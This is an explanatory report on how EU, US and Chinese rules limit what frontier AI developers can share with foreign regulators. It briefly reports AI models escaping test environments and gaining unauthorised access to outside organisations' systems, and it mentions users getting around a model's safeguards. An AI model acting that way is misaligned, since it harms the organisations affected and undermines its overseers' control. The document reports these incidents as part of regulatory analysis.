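# Limits on sharing frontier AI model information with foreign regulators under security and data laws

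## What frontier AI developers must give regulators

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are trained on very large collections of text, images and code, and can write software, answer scientific questions and work through long computer tasks with little supervision. Few companies can afford to build one. Most of these companies are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but several are Chinese, and Mistral is French. Their customers live all over the world, so governments outside a developer's home country also want to know what a model can do, how the developer tested it and what happened when something went wrong.

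The information regulators request is often sensitive. A useful report on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon has to describe what the model got right, and an incident log may contain real users' conversations. Governments restrict sending such material abroad, so one government can require a developer to hand over information that another forbids it to share. The severity of this conflict depends first on what regulators can demand.

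### Six kinds of information

The material differs a good deal in form and in the harm it could do in the wrong hands.

| Kind | Typical contents | What makes it sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive documentation | Architecture and size of the model, training method, origin of the training data, computing power used | Trade secrets, and technical detail that could help a rival build a similar model |
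| Evaluation results with sample transcripts | Test methods, scores, and excerpts of what the model wrote or did | Transcripts can contain the very instructions for which the testers were probing |
| Security measures | How the developer guards its servers against theft and contains a model during tests | An attacker could use the description as a guide |
| Incident reports | Sequence of events, harm done, corrective steps | Users' conversations, names of victims, weaknesses that nobody has yet repaired |
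| Access to a running model | The ability to send prompts and read replies, sometimes with safeguards switched off | The tester can use the model's capabilities, though the developer keeps the model itself |
| Source code or model weights | The developer's programs, or the learned numbers that make up the trained model | Whoever holds the weights can run the model |

A developer can review documentation, evaluation results, security descriptions and incident reports before sending them and, where the law permits, leave passages out. Live access is harder to control because nobody knows in advance what the model will produce when a regulator's tester questions it. If the developer hands over a copy of the weights, it cannot take the copy back and must rely on the recipient to keep it secure.

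### The AI Office's powers

The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its heaviest duties for such models fall on providers (the Act's word for developers) of general-purpose models with systemic risk, EU law's nearest category to frontier models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers. The European Parliament and Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the "Digital Omnibus on AI", and the current consolidated text dates from 27 July 2026.

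*Article 53* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated edition, requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation and keep it up to date, including the training and testing process and the results of evaluations. An annex to the Act sets the minimum contents, including the architecture, the number of parameters, the provenance of the data and the computing power used in training. Providers must supply the documentation to the AI Office or a national authority only on request. Developers who publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duty, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so frontier developers cannot avoid the duty through an open release.

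*Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave); assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack. Only incident reporting requires providers to send information without being asked, and they must do so "without undue delay".

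The Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code of 2025, details these duties. Developers can follow it to show that they meet the Act's requirements, and those that don't sign must show another adequate means of compliance. Signatories give the AI Office a safety and security Model Report for each model, which explains the risks they examined, the tests they ran and why they judged release acceptable, and includes samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The Commission has also issued a template for reporting serious incidents, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. The Code sets deadlines for the duty to report these incidents "without undue delay". A signatory must submit a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious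 cybersecurity breach (including theft of the model's weights), ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A developer that needs a foreign government's permission to describe an incident therefore has very little time to get it.

If the Commission cannot tell from the material it has whether a provider complies, it can request more. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's edition, covers the documentation under Articles 53 and 55 and "any additional information" necessary for assessing compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. Requests can also originate with the Scientific Panel, an advisory body of 60 independent experts, according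 to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A provider may answer through its lawyers but remains fully responsible for what they send.

The AI Office also has a more intrusive power, which is to evaluate a model itself. Under *Article 92*, also in the European Commission's edition, it may do this on either of two grounds after consulting the AI Board, where the member states are represented. The first is to assess compliance when the answers to an Article 91 request are insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risk at EU level, in particular after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, and in this case the Act does not require the AI Office to request information first. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It may request access to the model through an application programming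 interface (API), which lets software send prompts and receive replies, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

*Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, backs both powers with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer for failing to comply with an information request, giving misleading answers or failing to provide access for an evaluation. It does not need to show that the model was unsafe.

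### What access to a model can include

Article 92 does not specify what "access" means in practice. The European Commission specified this in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted on 20 July. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Article 2 of that regulation requires the Commission to specify in a formal decision the technical means, model components and conditions of access, including a time limit. The decision may also prescribe how fast the model must respond. The main limit on this power is that access must suit the evaluation's objectives. Within that limit, access can include an API, internal access, source code, model weights, the infrastructure on which the model runs, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction.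 Access may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", but is not limited to those levels. The provider must also make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation.

The Commission will not necessarily take a copy of the weights. An evaluator can work with them on the developer's own machines, for example to measure the model's internal activity. The regulation does not state that access to weights must involve handing over a file, but it does not rule that out. Article 92 names source code but not weights, so a provider asked for weights might argue that the Commission's list goes beyond the Act. The Commission could reasonably reply that the phrase "further appropriate technical means" covers them.

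The same article lets the Commission require the provider to disable logging that could track or record the Commission's use of the model, as far as this is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This prevents a developer from seeing the test questions and training the next version to pass them. However, it could cause problems for a developer that must account to its own government for what it releases abroad, because the disabled logs would have recorded what the Commission received from the model.

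Independent experts, as well as Commission officials, may receive access. The experts must have no disqualifying ties to the provider, and the Commission looks at contracts going back at least twelve months. They must also commit to confidentiality and maintain adequate security throughout their appointment. The provider may object to an expert if it gives reasons. The implementing regulation sets conditions on independence, competence and security but not on nationality, which is decisive under some export rules.

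Procedural rules on transmission and deadlines affect a developer facing conflicting demands from governments. Providers normally send documents to the Commission digitally, with a qualified electronic signature. If a provider shares information in real time through an API, the Commission defines the method and duration, so disclosure can be continuous. A provider can also request a longer deadline before the original one expires, giving reasons, and the Commission then considers whether the delay would harm its investigation. A pending export licence application looks like a natural reason to offer, although the regulation does not mention that case and the Commission can refuse.

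### The requests of 2026

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, with a transition for models already on the market by then, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) in the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor. The European Commission began enforcing them on 2 August 2026 (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). In between, the AI Office received information and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission still describes these dialogues as the "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not sufficient. It adds that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice.

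Developers have therefore given the AI Office much of its information voluntarily, without a formal demand. This matters when a foreign law restricts disclosure, because a developer that volunteers a document cannot later claim that EU authorities compelled the disclosure.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 under the heading "Simple request for information", according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Henna Virkkunen, the EU technology commissioner, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission asked how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside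 evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients of the security questions, but said some providers had received none because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months.

Of the six kinds, these were requests for descriptions of security measures and of practice, not for access or weights. "Simple" is also a term in EU competition procedure, where a company that receives a simple request can be fined for a false answer, but for not answering only after a formal decision. Euractiv describes a similar process here, in which the Commission can send a further request if a company does not reply, and a fine for not replying becomes possible only after that. Article 101 does not distinguish between first and second requests,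 so this process seems to be a matter of practice, and a developer would be unwise to treat the first request as optional.

Incidents during the summer led to a second set of requests. An OpenAI agent (a model that acts on its own using software tools) escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists this topic alongside model monitoring and AI that improves itself.

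Five days later, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's account of the Euronews story in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office sent formal requests because it judged those documents insufficient. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU.

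By early December the Commission had received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and was still assessing them. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or slip to January, and a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had so far "only sent requests for information" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So the Commission had not yet used its power to demand access to a model in either case.

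Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. Both happened during testing, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption depends on the stage a model has reached, so it should be weaker for a test of a model that is already on sale. If the narrower reading of the Act prevails, the AI Office loses its legal power to demand records of models that nobody outside the company has used, which are some of the most sensitive material a developer has.

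### American filings and testing by agreement

Two American states also require reports, on a much smaller scale. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither law has an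 equivalent of the EU's power to demand model weights.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, and the UK's AI Security Institute do their hands-on testing of models largely under agreements negotiated with developers. EU bodies have also benefited from voluntary cooperation. Anthropic offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency before the AI Office could compel anything, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. When testing is by agreement, a developer can withhold a file or insist that testers work on its premises if another country's law prevents fuller access, but under Article 92 of the EU AI Act the Commission sets the terms.

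### Laws that may stand in the way

Four kinds of law may restrict what a developer can give foreign regulators. US export controls can require a licence before certain technical information goes abroad or reaches a foreign national inside the United States. Secrecy laws forbid developers from sharing classified information, which they may hold through work with defence or intelligence agencies. EU data protection law sets conditions on sending personal data, including many user conversations, outside the European Economic Area. China requires official approval before certain data and technology leave the country, and forbids companies from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without permission.

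## US export controls on technical documents and test results

US export controls cover information as well as goods. A developer that emails a controlled test result to a regulator in Brussels, or uploads it to a server there, has exported it, even if the regulator asked for it. Most of what developers write about their models can leave the United States freely, but the controls can apply to detailed results of dangerous-capability tests, which safety regulators particularly want to see.

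Technical documents and test results can fall under either of two sets of US export regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items. An item under the ITAR is outside the EAR, so exporters normally check the ITAR first.

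### Working through the test

Before sending a document abroad, a developer has to establish:

1. whether it contains "technology" (the EAR's term) or "technical data" (the ITAR's);
2. whether that information is already public;
3. which entry on a control list covers it;
4. who will receive it, and where;
5. whether an exception removes the need for a licence.

"Technology" is information necessary for the development, production or use of a controlled item, and "technical data" is the equivalent for military items. Whether a document is controlled therefore depends more on what a reader could do with it than on its subject. A model's answers to a virology test might explain how to grow a virus, but a report that it answered most of the questions correctly would not.

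Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that both definitions depend on content, so a missile schematic is controlled whether an engineer drew it or a model generated it. The article reports tests by the Law Reform Institute, a legal policy group, on public models from four leading US developers. When asked plain questions, with no attempt to get around safeguards, every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one weapons category. The testers did not build anything to check the answers and have not named the categories, so the results show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

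The EAR and the ITAR both exempt public information. The EAR excludes "published" information, which anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, including from an ordinary website. The ITAR's "public domain" exclusion is narrower and depends on listed channels such as bookshops, public libraries and university research. Much of a system card (the public report that accompanies a model's release) therefore needs no further analysis. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) points out that confidential test results generally don't qualify. Giving them to the AI Office does not publish them, because the office must keep them confidential.

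A model's answer can be harder to classify when it combines public sources, because the combination may be new even if each fact is already public. A new combination can count as controlled information. A developer can remove doubt about whether scores and test methods are controlled by publishing them first, but publishing instructions for making a toxin would not be sensible.

If the information is not public, the developer checks whether a control list covers it. *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk*, an older forum post, identifies the main biological entries on the EAR's Commerce Control List as 1C351 (pathogens), 1C353 (their genetic material) and 1E001 (related technology). The ITAR's list includes biological agents designed or modified for military use. Information that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry can usually go to an allied country without a licence. However, CSET's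 *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics* describes "catch-all" controls as applying to any type of US item if the exporter knows of certain weapons-related uses. A report to a European safety regulator would not normally raise concern about such uses.

The recipient's nationality matters as well as the destination. Releasing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States is a deemed export to that person's country, so an American who shares controlled biological prompts with a Canadian colleague in New York has exported them to Canada. Under the EAR, nationality depends on the recipient's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, but under the ITAR, every citizenship the person has held counts. A researcher born in China who is now a German citizen is German under the EAR, and both German and Chinese under the ITAR. The EAR also applies after the document has left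 the United States. If a Commission official in Brussels shows it to a Brazilian expert there, US law can treat that as a further export to Brazil.

### Why biological safety tests are a problem

The clearest examples of controlled information come from developers' tests of whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Bloomfield and colleagues describe evaluators giving a model multi-step tasks, such as designing pathogen sequences and drafting matching laboratory protocols. The evaluators also ask short factual questions, hold long conversations about weapons design, and record how easily they could get past the model's safeguards.

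The prompts may contain controlled information, because specialists write them. The model's answers and the report on them may contain it even if the prompts don't. Many of the specialists are foreign, so one round of testing could need several authorisations from two agencies. An authorisation can take a month or more, while competition pushes developers to finish testing within weeks. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers must then delay a release, lose expertise by limiting the work to US citizens, or risk breaking the law.

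The three lawyers also identify a problem for Americans who take part in testing, because the EAR prohibits US persons anywhere from giving support that they know "may assist or benefit" biological weapons development. The lawyers think good-faith testing falls outside this prohibition, but BIS has not confirmed this.

Khawam and Schnabel's reading of the regulations is persuasive, because the definitions contain no exception for safety testing and confidential transcripts are not published information. The evidence that the rules delay testing is weaker, and consists mainly of OpenAI's complaint about them. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) highlights enforcement cases over chip-design software, chipmaking equipment and sensors, but none over an AI evaluation. Khawam and Schnabel work at the Law Reform Institute, so its tests are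 not independent support for their argument.

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the controls also have a benefit. They give developers a reason to test models before release, because a developer may be responsible for an unlicensed export if its public model gives controlled information to a foreign user. But a test transcript can be more sensitive than anything the public model would write, because evaluators often work with safeguards switched off.

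### OpenAI's request

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that BIS and DDTC should issue general authorisations for exports and deemed exports connected with AI safety work, or confirm that companies don't need them (Lehane, 2025). The request covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and "other sensitive" fields. Either step would have let companies test with vetted staff without applying for a licence each time.

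Bloomfield and colleagues proposed something similar but with more conditions. They wanted immediate guidance and faster handling of applications, followed by an EAR exception and a matching ITAR exemption for approved organisations. The conditions might include staff screening, record-keeping, audits and limits on nationality.

Neither agency appears to have answered publicly. BIS issued a major rule in November 2026, but it mainly concerned chips and data centres. Even a favourable answer might not help a developer respond to a request from Brussels, because both proposals were about testing. An authorisation for "vetted personnel" who test a model would not necessarily cover officials who read about the results afterwards.

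### Ways to send controlled information

The simplest solution is for exports to the destination not to need a licence. Bloomfield and colleagues write that exporters can send certain biological technologies without a licence to members of the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls against chemical and biological weapons. The group has 43 members, including every EU country.

How much a country's Australia Group membership helps depends on the control list entry. The EAR has three levels of chemical and biological control. At the strictest, an exporter needs a licence for every destination, even Canada. The second exempts Australia Group members, and the third applies to even fewer countries. For listed pathogens and the technology to develop or produce them, *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk* cites the paragraph that sets the strictest level. If that level applies to the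 information in a transcript, the developer needs a licence to show it to a French official in Brussels, even though France is an Australia Group member.

License Exception GOV looks more promising because it is for exports to governments. Bloomfield and colleagues describe it as available to foreign ministries, agencies and international organisations that work with the United States or an ally on counterproliferation or biodefence. The full text of section 740.11, in the eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, is less helpful to the AI Office than that description suggests.

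The relevant paragraph of the exception covers agencies of "cooperating governments", meaning the national governments listed in Country Group A:1, plus Singapore and Taiwan. The AI Office belongs to the European Commission, not to a national government. A note extends the exception to civil intergovernmental organisations, but only if every member is a cooperating government. The list broadly follows membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group. It omits Cyprus, which has not joined the group, and Malta, so on that basis the EU as a whole does not qualify.

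The note also lists the European Aviation Safety Agency, an EU body, as an organisation that falls outside the exception. The precedent is close but not exact, because the agency's members include non-EU countries such as Iceland. Arguing that the Commission is not an intergovernmental organisation would not help, because the Commission would then fit no category in the paragraph. The AI Office almost certainly cannot use the exception.

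A national regulator in Germany or France could use the licence exception, as could the UK's AI Security Institute. The exception covers all items for an agency's official use within a cooperating government's territory, except those on a list that does not mention biological technology as such. The same transcript might therefore go to the UK institute without a licence but not to the AI Office. Sending it through a German agency would not help, because the exception covers that agency's own use and not forwarding to the AI Office.

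The exclusions cover "cybersecurity items", a category that includes some technology for software that breaks into computers, so sharing detailed results of a hacking evaluation may require another legal basis even when the recipient is a national regulator. Incident reports are sometimes easier to share, because the control list entry for this technology does not apply to information exchanged to respond to a cyber incident. That carve-out is for organisations that carry out or coordinate the repair, and the AI Office may not be one.

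Another part of section 740.11 allows US agencies to export items for official programmes with foreign governments or international organisations. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation could perhaps share test results with the AI Office under this exception, if the two had a suitable programme. It could not simply forward a developer's report, because the exception does not cover agencies acting as a "transmittal agent" for someone outside the government. Private companies can also export in support of such programmes, but they need a contract with a US agency and its written authorisation, and the provision excludes items controlled for chemical or biological weapons reasons.

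The remaining option is a licence. BIS and DDTC can both issue multi-year authorisations for repeated transfers to named foreign parties, which would suit a developer that expects to report to the AI Office regularly. The developer would have to apply early, because the Code of Practice requires incident reports within days, and Miller & Chevalier report that BIS processed applications more slowly on average in 2025 and early 2026. An authorisation that names the Commission's current experts would also need amending when the Commission appoints new ones.

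There are few other ways to share ITAR technical data with foreign regulators. The ITAR has exemptions for Canada, the UK and Australia, but they exclude controlled information about biological agents. Inviting foreign officials to read the papers in California does not avoid the restrictions either, because showing controlled information to a foreign national counts as an export even within the United States.

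### Model weights since January 2025

The rules for model weights changed twice in less than two years. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It added certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers have not released the weights, to the Commerce Control List. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), the new entry, 4E091, covered weights from training runs of more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers would have needed a licence to export these weights to any country, and BIS would have reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. This would have almost entirely barred developers from giving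 the Commission a copy.

The entry never took practical effect. Two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in the regulations. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remained legally in effect. The law firm Pillsbury warned clients that they might still face some exposure because of a five-year limitation period.

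The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally rescinded the rule through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this removed entry 4E091. The control list therefore no longer has an entry specifically for model weights.

Developers may still need a licence to send weights abroad. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter, and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that it has done so increasingly. It sent one to Anthropic in June 2026 about the Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown (2026). It is also unsettled whether exporting the weights of a model that can write out controlled information on request counts as exporting that information. BIS has issued no authoritative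 guidance even on the simpler question of model outputs.

Remote access is easier to arrange. BIS has long held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on a US server, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the November rule narrows this position. The new restrictions cover large amounts of computing power for companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. They do not cover a European regulator that sends prompts to a model. A developer could therefore usually give the AI Office API access to a model in the United States without exporting the model. The developer could still export controlled technology if the model included some in a reply, and neither side would know in advance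 whether it would.

### A Model Report for Brussels

Suppose an American developer that has signed the Code of Practice prepares a Model Report for the AI Office, with sample transcripts in the biological chapter. The readers will be Commission officials in Brussels and outside experts from Britain and Brazil, plus one German citizen born in China. The developer could sort the report as follows.

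| Part of the report | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Passages and scores from the public system card | Free | Already published |
| Unpublished scores and a general account of the tests | Probably free | They do not explain how to make or use a controlled item |
| Reasons for judging release acceptable | Probably free | Same reason, unless they repeat technical details from the tests |
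| Model architecture and training method | Probably free | No entry specifically covers the model, though a BIS letter could |
| Security measures | Probably free | General descriptions match no entry; details of encryption or hacking tools need a separate check |
| Specialists' unpublished test questions and model answers | Licensable if specific enough | They may contain technology for producing a listed pathogen or toxin |
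| Sample transcripts with graders' comments | Licensable if specific enough | Same reason, and the comments may add information |
| Material on biological agents modified for military use | Needs DDTC authorisation | ITAR technical data |

A transcript may mix useful laboratory advice with errors that a novice could not recognise. Once a specialist grader has marked each step as right or wrong, the document is closer to working instructions. A developer might therefore be able to send an unmarked excerpt but have to withhold the marked version, even though a regulator needs the marks to judge how capable the model is.

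If the transcripts contain technology at the EAR's strictest level of biological control, the developer needs a licence for every reader. At the second level, it needs no licence for the Commission officials or the British expert, because their countries belong to the Australia Group. It does need one for the Brazilian expert, since Brazil is not a member. The expert with German citizenship counts as German under the EAR and raises no extra difficulty. For any ITAR material, that expert's Chinese nationality at birth would probably be decisive, because the State Department has a policy of denying exports of military items to China.

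The developer does not control which officials open the file after the upload, and the EU sets no nationality condition for outside experts. A licence that restricted readers by nationality would work only if the Commission agreed to enforce the restriction. The developer would probably send most of the report on time and hold back a few pages while it applied for a licence.

### Disclosures to Chinese authorities

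The same report would be much harder to send to a Chinese regulator. China is not in the Australia Group, and its government is not a cooperating government under License Exception GOV. A developer would need a licence to send controlled biological technology and would be unlikely to get one. It would also have to consider end-use controls on information that is not on any control list, because a civilian agency might share the report with the military. The problem seldom arises for now because the leading American developers do not offer their chatbots in mainland China.

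US licence conditions can also affect models trained in China. Since January 2026, BIS has considered licences for some advanced chips case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the assurances BIS requires when the buyer rents out computing power. One is that nobody will transfer weights trained on the chips to an end user not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS agrees. A Chinese regulator that asked for a copy of those weights might count as an undisclosed end user.

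Since April 2025, a separate Justice Department rule on bulk sensitive data, 28 CFR Part 202, has prohibited or restricted certain transactions that give countries of concern, including China and Russia, access to sensitive personal data about Americans. The rule covers human genomes from more than 100 people, biometric identifiers such as face scans from more than 1,000, and health or financial data from more than 10,000. Certain data linked to the US government, such as precise locations around listed sensitive sites, has no minimum. The rule applies even if the data doesn't include names.

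An ordinary incident report would rarely reach these numbers. A large log of user conversations could, since people ask chatbots about their illnesses and debts. Even then, it is uncertain whether the rule covers giving the log to a regulator. The rule applies to data brokerage (selling data, licensing access to it or similar commercial dealings) and to vendor, employment and investment agreements. A developer could argue that a compulsory filing is none of these. But the rule expressly exempts data that companies must submit to get drugs and medical devices approved abroad, which suggests that it would otherwise cover some regulatory filings. It has no such exemption for AI models.

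The legal position is clearer if the developer hires a Chinese company to prepare the filing and gives it access to the log. That is a vendor agreement, which the rule allows for most kinds of data only if the developer follows federal security requirements. The rule prohibits such agreements for bulk human genomic data.

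## The 2026 US licence orders on access to Anthropic's models

Under the ordinary export rules, a developer can usually let a foreign regulator query a model over the internet without a licence, as long as the model stays on American servers. But for 18 days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, with no exception for allied governments.

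### Eighteen days in June

Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations. Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June, was a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to stop it from finding such weaknesses. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved it, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

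On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter about both models. Bloomberg obtained a copy and quoted its main sentence in a story that News Times also ran as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. The requirement had no end date, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

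The export rules define "foreign person" broadly. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the term covers anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, as well as entities not incorporated there. The order therefore applied to a Commission official in Brussels and to Anthropic's foreign staff in San Francisco.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Less capable models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier given about 200 organisations a version called Mythos Preview, and that some of them, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, kept it.

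The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was evaluating, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The British government asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports. The institute's loss of access is the best evidence that such an order can stop official safety testing. As a national body, the institute might normally benefit from the licence exception for cooperating governments, but the letter required an individual licence and apparently allowed no exceptions.

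Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter on 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Organisations listed in an annex could use Mythos 5 again without a licence, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The annex listed roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Quartz (2026), and Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time. Fable 5 remained under the original restriction. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* notes. OpenAI did this at the government's request.

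A third letter, dated 30 June, withdrew the controls on both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). He did not concede that the department had lacked the power to impose the controls, so it could use the same reasoning again.

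### The security case

Lutnick's first letter cited a risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. That fear had some basis, because the preview version of Mythos had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had warned about the model's hacking abilities and held it back from wide release. Users who got around Fable 5's safeguards might gain some of the same abilities from a product anyone could buy.

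Shortly before the order, another company told officials that it had found a way to do this, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Wall Street Journal identified the source as the chief executive of Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a senior White House official told Politico that officials had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls as a "last resort".

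A worldwide order can also be defended, because a ban limited to hostile countries would have been easy to get around. A Russian or Chinese intelligence agency would be unlikely to open an account in its own name and could instead use a front company in a friendly country. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), doubts much of the legal reasoning behind the order but accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis.

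Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix the flaws, and that this turned up only minor, already public vulnerabilities that other available models could also find. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order took a useful tool away from people who defend computer systems.

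The government has not published the tests that would settle this disagreement. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also in the Commerce Department, carries out such assessments. Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing the problem as small. But even if the government was right about the danger, it is hard to see how cutting off British government testers reduced it, since they could have found further weaknesses in the safeguards.

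### The two legal grounds

Commerce has used "is informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security notes. In the letter to Anthropic, Lutnick relied on two provisions.

One was section 4817 of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

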